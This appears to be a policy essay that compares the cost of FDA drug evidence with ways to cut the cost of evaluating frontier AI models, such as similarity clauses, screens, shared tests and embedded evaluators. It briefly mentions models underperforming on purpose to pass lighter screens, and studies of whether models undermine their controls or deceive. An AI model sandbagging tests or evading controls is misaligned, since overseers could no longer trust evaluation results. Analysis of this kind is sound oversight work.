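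Much of the cost of launching a generic drug has moved from trials to patent disputes. The typical new drug had one listed patent in the mid-1980s and seven by 2012–2014. If the original maker sues promptly, the FDA must normally delay approval of the generic for up to 30 months while the court considers the case, even if the patent turns out to be worthless. Hemphill and Sampat calculate that a year's delay could be worth $320 million to the maker of a drug with $1 billion in annual sales. But generic companies often win these cases, and the time between a new drug's launch and the first generic approval has stayed fairly steady at 12 to 14 years.

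### Fees in exchange for deadlines

By the early 1990s the FDA was taking about two years to review a typical new drug. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to meet deadlines. It later promised to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. No law forces it to meet these targets, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

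Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the fall, or six to seven months per drug, to the fee laws, with most of the effect in the first five years. At the 11% cost of capital that Sertkaya and colleagues used, adding those months back would raise the cost of an approved drug by about $55 million. The fees came to roughly $340 million in 2008. Even if all of that were charged to the 20 to 30 new drugs approved in a typical year, it would come to only $11 million to $17 million per drug, so the industry had good reason to accept the fees in exchange for faster approval.

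Patients also gained on average. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated that the drugs companies submitted under the fee system and later withdrew for safety reasons caused a loss of at most 56,000 life-years. Philipson and Sun valued the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. With the lowest gain and the highest safety cost, the net gain is $1.4 billion.

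Philipson and colleagues calculated the life-years gained by estimating the economic gains and converting them into health, not by counting patients who survived. The result therefore shares some of the weakness of Peltzman's study of the 1962 law, which valued drugs by what people paid for them. The estimate of harm also leaves out drugs that stayed on the market with serious new warnings.

Those warnings were central to a 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter (later a co-author of *An FDA for AI?*), Zucker and Avorn, which found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA pointed out errors in their data, and Carpenter published a correction but accused the agency of missing warnings too. In the revised analysis, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the FDA's strongest warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226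 other drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

The difference remained after the correction, but it rests on about 13 problem drugs in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other. At the lower rate, the near-deadline group would have had about four problem drugs instead of 13. Reviewers may also take longer over drugs that already look risky, in which case the deadline would not be the cause. The finding is still compatible with a large average benefit from faster review, because a fixed date can speed up most decisions and still lead to mistakes in the few that needed another month.

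### Why fees worked less well for generics

Congress introduced similar fees for generic drugs in 2012, but the median approval time rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, suggests that the reason was political, because faster review of new drugs helped companies, patients and the FDA, whereas faster review of generics took money from companies whose patents had expired. The 1984 law had given the FDA 180 days to decide on a generic, but no one could enforce that limit.

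In 2017 the FDA changed its priorities under a new commissioner, Scott Gottlieb. It published a list of off-patent drugs that had no generic version, and a new law required it to give priority to unprotected drugs with three or fewer approved manufacturers. Competition is especially valuable in these markets. FDA data showed that a generic sold for only 6% less than the original when it was the only one, but for 48% less when there were two.

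Approvals rose from 54 a month in the two years before Gottlieb took over to 73 a month during his tenure, then fell to 61 a month. Inflation-adjusted prescription drug prices rose 3.7% in the two years before he took over and fell 1.5% in the two years after. They fell another 5.1% while approvals were slowing, so the number of approvals can't be the only influence on prices. New competitors may take time to affect prices, though.

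Mulligan used a model of competition to estimate the value of additional generics. In the model, when the patent expires on a drug that earned its inventor $100 million a year, the first generic brings buyers and sellers a combined benefit of $47.3 million a year, but approval costs use up $41.2 million of that. A second generic adds $12.4 million in benefits and only $2.1 million in approval costs. After Mulligan subtracted the value of new drugs that companies would not develop because they expected lower profits, the first generic left society slightly worse off, and the second and third left it better off.

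On this calculation, changes in generic competition between 2012 and 2020 were worth about 1% of a drug's revenue under patent, and nearly two-thirds of the gain came after 2016. The 1% figure depends on the assumption that patents were already the right length. Mulligan did not measure how strongly innovation responds to profits, but chose a value to fit that assumption. The result is therefore stronger evidence for giving priority to the second and third generics than for the 1% figure.

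### Accelerated approval

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, under pressure from people with HIV who could not wait for long trials. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains that a company can win approval based on a surrogate end point instead of a direct measure of benefit, but must then run a confirmatory trial. For early HIV drugs, the surrogate was a rise in a type of immune cell. Companies now use the pathway heavily for cancer drugs.

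The savings come from smaller and shorter trials. Suppose a cancer drug lowers the share of patients who die within two years from 10% to 8%. A trial would need about 3,200 patients per group to detect that, by the sample-size formula used earlier for antidepressants. If the drug also raises the share of patients whose tumours shrink from 20% to 40%, a trial of tumour shrinkage needs about 80 per group and can finish in months. The company still has to pay for the larger trial later, but it can sell the drug in the meantime.

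That arrangement weakens the company's reason to finish the confirmatory trial, since a bad result could end its sales. Carpenter and Ezell reported that companies are generally slow to finish follow-up studies. An error can last for years, as it did with Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011, a larger trial found no benefit in 2019, and the agency withdrew the approval only in 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants approval.

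Accelerated approval may also let less safe drugs onto the market. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites a finding that drugs approved through accelerated pathways were 3.5 times as likely to receive the FDA's strongest warning after reaching the market. Part of that difference may reflect the diseases involved, since doctors accept more toxic drugs for a deadly cancer than for a mild condition. The same review cites an estimate that 20% of all new drugs receive such a warning or leave the market within 25 years, so ordinary approval also misses many safety problems.

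### The Covid vaccines of 2020

Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020 and made the first batch for trials by 7 February. In March, the drug industry's trade association called 12 to 18 months a best-case estimate for a vaccine to reach the public. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, about 11 months after Moderna settled on its design.

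The companies saved time by doing steps in parallel that they would normally do in sequence. They could afford to manufacture doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked because a $20 billion federal programme, Operation Warp Speed, paid for research and ordered doses in advance. By the end of December, manufacturers had distributed at least 14 million doses in the United States. The FDA used its emergency powers to decide on Pfizer's application in three weeks. Gathering evidence did not become much cheaper, since the two trials together enrolled more than 70,000 people. The main concession was shorter follow-up, with a median of about two months after the final dose. Doctors recognised a rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, only after millions of people had received the vaccines.

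Mulligan estimated the cost of a six-month delay in two ways. The simpler method counts deaths. The United States was losing 500,000 people a year to Covid, and Mulligan assumed that a vaccine would prevent 90% of deaths if people behaved as before. Each death counted as a loss of $2.1 million, which is well below the usual value because most of those who died were old or already ill. Half a year's delay then costs

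**0.5 × 500,000 × 0.9 × $2.1 million = $0.47 trillion**

The other method counts the work, schooling and ordinary life that people gave up to avoid infection. Mulligan had estimated that a complete shutdown of non-essential activity for six months would cost $4.3 trillion and reduce private production by 25.4%. If a vaccine raises production by 5%, six months without it costs 5/25.4 of that sum, or $0.85 trillion. If it also halves deaths, the delay costs another $0.26 trillion, for a total of $1.11 trillion. Across the effects that Mulligan considered plausible, the total ranges from $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion.

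Most of that range comes from the assumed effect on production, which Mulligan did not measure. Mulligan had also worked for the White House economic council, and the study credits the council's 2019 vaccine report with speeding up the programme. But even at the lowest estimate of the benefit, $0.47 trillion for six months, Operation Warp Speed would have paid for itself by bringing the vaccines forward by eight days. Few other drugs could justify building factories before it was clear they would succeed.

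### Large simple trials

Trials can also become cheaper if they collect less information and use existing staff and records. Britain's RECOVERY trial began in March 2020 and assigned hospital patients with Covid at random to usual care or to one of several existing drugs. Doctors filled in short online forms, and researchers tracked deaths partly through national health records. By June, the researchers had enrolled more than 11,500 patients and found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

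A more conventional trial involves work and expense that this approach avoids. Gotham, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Cost analysis of the TB-PRACTECAL clinical trial on novel tuberculosis treatment regimens*, went through the accounts of a trial that Médecins Sans Frontières ran in Belarus, South Africa and Uzbekistan. It enrolled 552 patients, each scheduled for 22 clinic visits over 108 weeks, and cost €33.9 million, or €61,460 per patient. The total is within the range of $7 million to $221 million that earlier studies gave for Phase 2 and 3 drug trials.

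Staff at the trial sites were the tuberculosis trial's largest expense, at about €19,700 per patient. RECOVERY relied heavily on doctors and nurses whom the National Health Service already employed. The health service bore most of the cost of their time, so dividing RECOVERY's research grants by its number of patients would understate its cost per patient. The tuberculosis trial also had to buy generators, laboratory equipment and air filters that a well-equipped hospital would already own. Later trials at the same sites can reuse them.

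Larger trials also cost less per patient. Planning, management, monitoring and other central work on the tuberculosis trial cost €8.8 million, or about €16,000 per patient. Spread over 11,500 patients, the same amount would be about €770 each. Testing several drugs in one trial saves more, because the drugs can share a comparison group. With 1,000 patients per group, four separate trials need 8,000 patients, while one trial of four drugs needs 5,000.

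RECOVERY suited this approach unusually well. It tested drugs whose side effects doctors already knew, in a common disease, and its main outcome was death within 28 days, which hospitals record anyway. A company testing a new drug needs laboratory results and detailed records of side effects, and a trial that skips them could miss a danger. Trials for slow diseases also have to follow patients for years, even if the forms are simple.

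### One pivotal trial instead of two

In February 2026 the FDA announced a change that could cut the cost of evidence for many drugs. Since the 1960s it had generally wanted two pivotal trials, the large trials a company relies on to prove that a drug works. Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, then the commissioner and his deputy, wrote that the agency would now normally ask for one trial, supported by other evidence, BioPharma Dive reported. That evidence can include animal studies, results from similar drugs or records of how the disease usually develops.

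Sertkaya and colleagues put the direct cost of Phase 3 at $89.3 million per candidate. If that paid for two equally expensive trials, dropping one would save about $45 million per candidate, or $68 million for each drug that goes on to FDA review. But Congress had allowed approval based on one trial since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out, and many companies were already using that option. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that since 2017 the most common number of supporting studies had been one. BioCentury, in *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026), therefore doubts that the single-trial default will produce the surge in drug development that Makary predicted.

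The second trial did protect patients against useless drugs that pass by luck. At the usual standard, such a drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial and about a 0.06% chance of passing two. The table assumes that a good drug has an 80% chance of passing each trial and that nobody considers any other evidence.

| Out of 100 candidate drugs | Good drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|
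| 50 work, one trial | 40 | 1.25 |
| 50 work, two trials | 32 | 0.03 |
| 10 work, one trial | 8 | 2.25 |
| 10 work, two trials | 6.4 | 0.06 |

When half the candidates work, dropping the second trial lets through eight more good drugs and about one more useless one. But when only one in ten works, more than a fifth of the drugs approved on one trial are useless. The FDA's revised draft guidance of June 2026 takes these odds into account. The FDA may accept a weaker statistical result in some circumstances, but it warns that the usual standard may be too weak for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before the trial (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). A company with one trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" result or strong supporting evidence (Latham & Watkins, *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating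 Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

Companies may spend some of the savings on making the remaining trial more reliable. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* gives the example of a 4% chance that a supply failure, such as drugs spoiling in transit, ruins a trial's data. Going from two independent trials to one would then raise the chance of losing all the trial data from 0.16% to 4%.

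Other recent changes shorten the time before or after the trials. In 2025 the FDA introduced vouchers that promise selected companies a decision within one to two months. In 2026 it told companies exactly which manufacturing data they need before a first human trial, because some had been submitting more than necessary. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) says this can save 6 to 12 months. This is the agency's own forecast, but the change costs almost nothing and addresses companies' habit of collecting data that a regulator might want, which Getz documented in later trials. In September 2026 the FDA also launched a pilot programme that pairs drug companies with research institutions to speed up first human trials (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

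How much companies save will also depend on regulators elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only when the results are exceptionally compelling. In September 2026 its leaders argued against making one trial a rigid default. A company that also wants to sell a drug in Europe may therefore still have to run a second trial.

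## Ways to contain the cost of evaluating AI models

Generic drugs are cheap to approve because their makers can rely on trials that another company has already run. AI developers could similarly save money by reusing results, sharing tests or reserving the most expensive work for the models that need it. The table shows how each design would affect the cost identity, in which F/N is a model's share of the cost of building tests, R is computing, H is expert work and D is the cost of delay. Most designs have no published cost data, and none has a before-and-after comparison for a safety evaluation.

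| Design | Lowers | May raise | Cost data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on tests of a similar model | R, H and D | Cost of correcting mistakes | None |
| Cheap screen before expensive tests | R, H and D | R for models that fail the screen | Savings for ranking models, not for finding dangerous ones |
| Shared software and results | F/N and R | F, if tests leak | Prices of tests, but not savings from sharing |
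| Deeper access for outside testers | R | H | None |
| Resident evaluators | D | H | One spending plan |
| Single standards body | F/N | D | None |
| Yearly audit of each developer | H | None directly | None |
| Testing during training | D | R | Small research models only |
| Monitoring after release | H and D before release | Spending after release | None |

### Relying on tests of a similar model

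The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers that sign must complete a full risk assessment before putting such a model on the EU market, and must normally bring in outside evaluators too.

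Appendix 2.2 of the Code relaxes some of these duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares the new model with a reference model, which must either have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. It makes the comparison separately for each risk, such as cyberattacks. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause that kind of harm.
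- The model scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the models, for example in their design or safeguards, would materially raise the risk.

The developer of a qualifying model does not have to use outside evaluators before release, give outsiders free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its safety report. The developer still has to make its own assessment, but Measure 1.2 lets it skip repeating any part of a model's earlier assessments that still applies.

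*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, it can give Sonnet similar safeguards and rely on the comparison. A new flagship can't rely on such a comparison because it scores higher than the models before it. The clause can therefore lower the average cost of testing each model, but not the cost of testing the first model of each generation.

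Suppose a developer releases a family of five models. A full evaluation costs $2 million, including the cost of delay, and checking that another model is similar to the first costs $0.2 million.

| Invented figures | Total | Average per model |
|---|---|---|
| All five get the full evaluation | $10.0 million | $2.00 million |
| Only the first gets it | $2.8 million | $0.56 million |
| The developer wrongly judged the third similar | $4.8 million | $0.96 million |
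| The fourth and fifth were built on that third model | $8.8 million | $1.76 million |
| The first turns out to be unsafe | $10.8 million | $2.16 million |

In this example, the third model is an update trained to work longer without supervision. The lightweight benchmarks contain only short questions, so the third model scores the same as the first, but it can now carry out a long cyberattack. When the developer finds out, it has to pay $2 million for the full evaluation it skipped. If the developer built the fourth and fifth models on the third, they need full evaluations as well.

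The last row is the most expensive because all four later models lose their reference model at the same time. The Code gives the developer six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. By then, the developer may already have released its next flagship.

These totals leave out the harm that a misjudged model could do. Each skipped evaluation saves $1.8 million. If a full evaluation would catch 60% of misjudgments and an undetected one causes $100 million of harm, skipping is worthwhile as long as the developer misjudges fewer than 3% of models. If the harm is $10 billion, the limit falls to 0.03%, or about one model in 3,300. Nobody has published how often developers misjudge models in this way.

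If a developer compared each update only with the one before it, several small, harmless gains in ability could also add up to a dangerous model. The Code seems to guard against this, because a model that skipped part of the full assessment does not appear to qualify as a reference for the next one.

### Screening before the expensive tests

A screen is a cheap check for whether a model needs expensive tests. The EU's computing threshold is especially cheap because the developer already knows how much computing it used. It is also crude, since better training methods let later models reach the same ability with less computing. The Code adds a finer screen, in which developers run lighter tests at chosen points in a model's life, such as after a certain amount of training, and widen the assessment if the results warrant it.

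With a screen, the average cost per model is

**s + a × f**

where s is the cost of the screen, f is the cost of a full evaluation and a is the share of models that the screen sends on to one. Screening saves money if a is below 1 − s/f. With a $0.2 million screen and a $2 million evaluation, the limit is 90%. A developer that screens only its flagships would probably exceed this, because nearly every new flagship would need the full evaluation anyway. It would then pay $2.2 million per model instead of $2 million.

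Flash-HELM, a cheaper version of the HELM question sets, shows that the approach works for ranking models. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, it runs a few questions on every model and uses more compute only on the leaders. Misjudging a weak model does little damage in a ranking, but a screen for dangerous abilities has to be much more sensitive, which makes it less economical.

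For example, suppose that ten of 100 models are dangerous. A screen catches nine of them and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 safe ones, so 27 models get the full evaluation. The total cost is $74 million, compared with $200 million for fully evaluating all 100, but the screen misses one dangerous model. A more sensitive screen catches all ten but flags 45 safe models, which raises the total by $56 million, to $130 million.

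A model can also pass a screen because the tester prompted it badly or because it underperformed on purpose. The Code requires safeguards against both problems in full evaluations and in the benchmarks used to show that two models are similar, but it doesn't hold its lighter tests to the same standard.

### Sharing tests and results

A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same test on the same model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* attributes much of this duplication to how testers report results. A PDF that gives a single score usually leaves out the prompts, the software around the model and the individual answers, so the next tester can't build on it.

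The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, created Every Eval Ever, a common format for recording these details. It comes with tools that check files and convert records from popular test software, such as HELM and Inspect AI. Common software lowers F because testers don't have to write the same code again. Shared results lower R for anyone who would otherwise have repeated the run.

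Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost about $171,000. If the group that ran the comparison shared its complete records, a second group could spend its budget on new variations of the test. The article suggests that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening tests combined. This is a guess, because the article includes no calculation, and shortened agent tests already cut costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Sharing also doesn't help the first group to test a new flagship model, because it has no earlier results to use.

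Detailed records also help testers find mistakes. The researchers who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard discovered from their logs that test data had leaked into one of the agent set-ups for τ-bench, and they removed it in December 2025.

Publishing the tests themselves is riskier, because the questions can end up in a later model's training data. Test designers can put a distinctive string of characters in their files so that developers can filter those files out, but this fails if someone copies the questions without the string. Designers can also keep some tasks secret. An earlier study of 17 agent benchmarks found that only five had adequate protection, while seven had no secret tasks and five had the wrong kind.

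Sharing a private test among developers can lower the cost per model even if the test eventually leaks. Suppose a test costs $2 million to build. If one developer uses it for four models, it costs $500,000 per model. If four developers share it and use it for 16 models, the cost falls to $125,000 per model. Even if a leak makes the shared test useless after six models, the cost is only about $333,000 per model.

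The greater danger is that nobody notices the leak and developers trust the scores. A model that has memorised the answers to a virology exam looks more dangerous than it is, which makes developers too cautious. They have more reason to keep tests of behaviour private than tests of knowledge, because a model that has seen the scenarios in a behaviour test may look safer than it is, leading them to take too few precautions. They also can't publish the full records of a successful cyberattack or weapons task, since these could help an attacker.

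### What better access buys

Outside testers can learn more on the same budget if the developer lets them see more of the model. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send queries and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk new model |
| AL2 | Some internal signals as well | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
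| AL3 | All internal signals, and the power to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

The internal signals at AL2 include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester at AL1 needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, a single query can show the 0.1% probability. This saves far fewer attempts on long agent tasks, because a model can reach the same result in many ways.

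Retraining at AL3 can reveal abilities that a model's safeguards normally hide. At any level, a tester who has seen the developer's methods and results can save work by looking for gaps in them instead of starting from scratch.

Giving evaluators better access takes up developers' staff time and creates security risks. Log-probabilities can reveal how large a model is, and a tester who works for several companies could accidentally pass one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each developer appoint one person to deal with evaluators and that both sides use standard terms, so they spend less time negotiating. AL1 would suit the later models in a family and cost little, if a developer wanted an outside check on its judgement that they were similar.

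Access also includes time. The text of the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR had ten for Mythos 5.1. If no other work overlapped with those 20 business days, a developer losing $100,000 a day would lose $2.8 million over the four weeks, more than the total evaluation cost in the family example.

### Resident evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company can start before a model is finished, which could lower D. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

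*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions and that Anthropic has no veto. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

The first major report under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a redaction clause can matter. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, but readers have to take METR's word for what the redacted evidence showed.

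OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

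Even an inexpensive evaluation is poor value if it ends without an answer. Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four groups in the pilot credible but agrees that it falls short of the promise. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to tell whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this.

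Whether residents save money overall depends on how much delay they prevent. Suppose six residents cost $3 million a year and the company releases six models in that time, or $0.5 million per model. If each day of delay costs the company $0.1 million, the residents pay for themselves by preventing five days of delay per release. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures that would test this.

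### Who pays the evaluators

The largest published sum for outside evaluation is a planned investment. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic's minimum share averages $200 million a year. If Anthropic released six models a year and spent all of that on evaluating them, it would pay about $33 million per model, far more than the cost of computing and human baselines in the earlier projection.

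The true cost per model could be much lower, because new capacity may also serve other developers and last beyond the five years. The $200 million is about 0.5% of the roughly $40 billion a year that Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure at its third-quarter rate. The plan still suggests that the company expects to spend more of its evaluation budget on people and organisations than on test runs.

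Paying an evaluator directly also weakens its independence. The EU Code defines an independent outside evaluator as one that does not depend financially on the developer, and Anthropic uses a similar standard. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company considers pooled or government funding better than its own arrangement with Accenture. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, which gives it another commercial interest in the industry.

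Bias can also come from sources other than a contract. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. More money could solve the staffing problem, and rules on conflicts of interest could reduce the influence of personal ties. But as long as access depends on Anthropic's permission, an evaluator has a reason to avoid offending the company.

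### A single standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to examine frontier models before release. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Technical experts would staff it, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

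Sharing a test set would save money mainly by reducing F/N. Suppose five developers each spend $4 million on a test set for two of their own models, or $2 million per model. If one body instead spends $6 million on a better set and uses it on all ten models, the cost falls to $0.6 million per model. But a flaw in the shared set would affect all ten results, whereas five separate sets would probably have different weaknesses. If the body had too few staff, developers would also have to wait for approval, which would raise D.

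Hassabis wants AI companies to fund the AI standards body he has proposed. *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026) reports that the body would need a lot of money to attract experts and pay for large-scale tests. A fee for each model would give companies a reason to present a new model as a minor update, while a levy based on revenue would cost them the same however many models they submitted. Companies might also want deadlines for the body's evaluations in return for their money, like the deadlines the FDA accepted.

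Critics quoted by 葉 doubt that an industry-funded body would put the public first. An analyst at Gartner, a research company, said that businesses have to favour their shareholders and that only outside regulation can balance shareholders' interests with the public's. Another critic expected the standards to reflect the interests of the regulated companies, because members' views tend to dominate standards-writing groups. This critic still preferred imperfect standards soon to perfect ones much later.

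One supporter pointed to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a better precedent than FINRA. American nuclear companies set it up after the Three Mile Island accident, and it sends experts from one plant to review another. Such peer review could make good use of scarce experts, though AI developers might be reluctant to show their methods to direct competitors.

### Yearly audits of developers

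Unlike a model evaluation, an audit examines the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. For example, a company's monitoring software may not cover every place where staff use its models. An auditor can check this once a year instead of before every release.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that the approach is workable. It examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single window from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

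A yearly audit costs little per model. If it costs $1.2 million and the company releases six models that year, each model's share is $0.2 million. But if the releases are two months apart, only one of the six will be the newest model when an audit takes place. If one of the other five had a dangerous ability, the auditor would not find it until the model had been in use for months, and might never find it.

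Audits can replace repeated checks of a company's procedures, but not the tests of each new flagship model. The EU Code requires a developer to review its safety framework at least every 12 months and also to assess each model before putting it on the market. Illinois requires yearly outside audits from 2028, but nobody knows yet what they will cost.

### Testing during training and monitoring after release

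Developers can test saved copies of a model, called checkpoints, while training continues. They spend more on computing but may avoid a delay at the end, or avoid finishing a model they can't release. Suppose a $100 million training run has a 2% chance of a flaw that would force the developer to start again. Ten rounds of light tests cost $200,000 in all and have a 50% chance of finding the flaw, if it exists, halfway through training, when half the money is still unspent. The tests save $500,000 on average, which is more than they cost.

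But frequent testing can be expensive. The research group EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 Pythia models, or 2,464 in all, and researchers later noted that testing every checkpoint could cost more than the training had. This example shows how a large number of tests can drive up costs, but it can't be used to estimate a frontier developer's costs, because Pythia's models were small and a frontier developer would test far fewer checkpoints.

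Results from a checkpoint may also be out of date when training ends, since later stages can add abilities or change behaviour. A developer that runs the same safety test on many checkpoints may also start to choose among them by their scores. If ten checkpoints are equally safe and random error typically moves a score by two points, the one with the best score will look about three points safer than it is. A separate test used only on the finished model would avoid this bias.

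Monitoring after release can find problems that no test anticipated. The EU Code suggests methods such as collecting user reports, paying outsiders who find faults and watching for known malicious software. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe, the developer must give some independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

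The access is free, but the evaluators still pay their staff, so part of the cost moves from the developer to them. The rest falls outside the cost identity, which counts only spending before release. If monitoring costs $0.1 million a month and a model stays on sale for a year, the developer spends $1.2 million that does not appear in its cost per model. Postponing tests until after release can therefore make evaluation look cheaper while total spending rises.

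The problem may also harm users and bystanders while the developer is still looking for it. That may be acceptable if the fault is minor and the developer can withdraw the model, but not if the developer has published the model's weights. Like a drug company with early approval, an AI developer whose model is already earning money would have a reason to put off the remaining tests.
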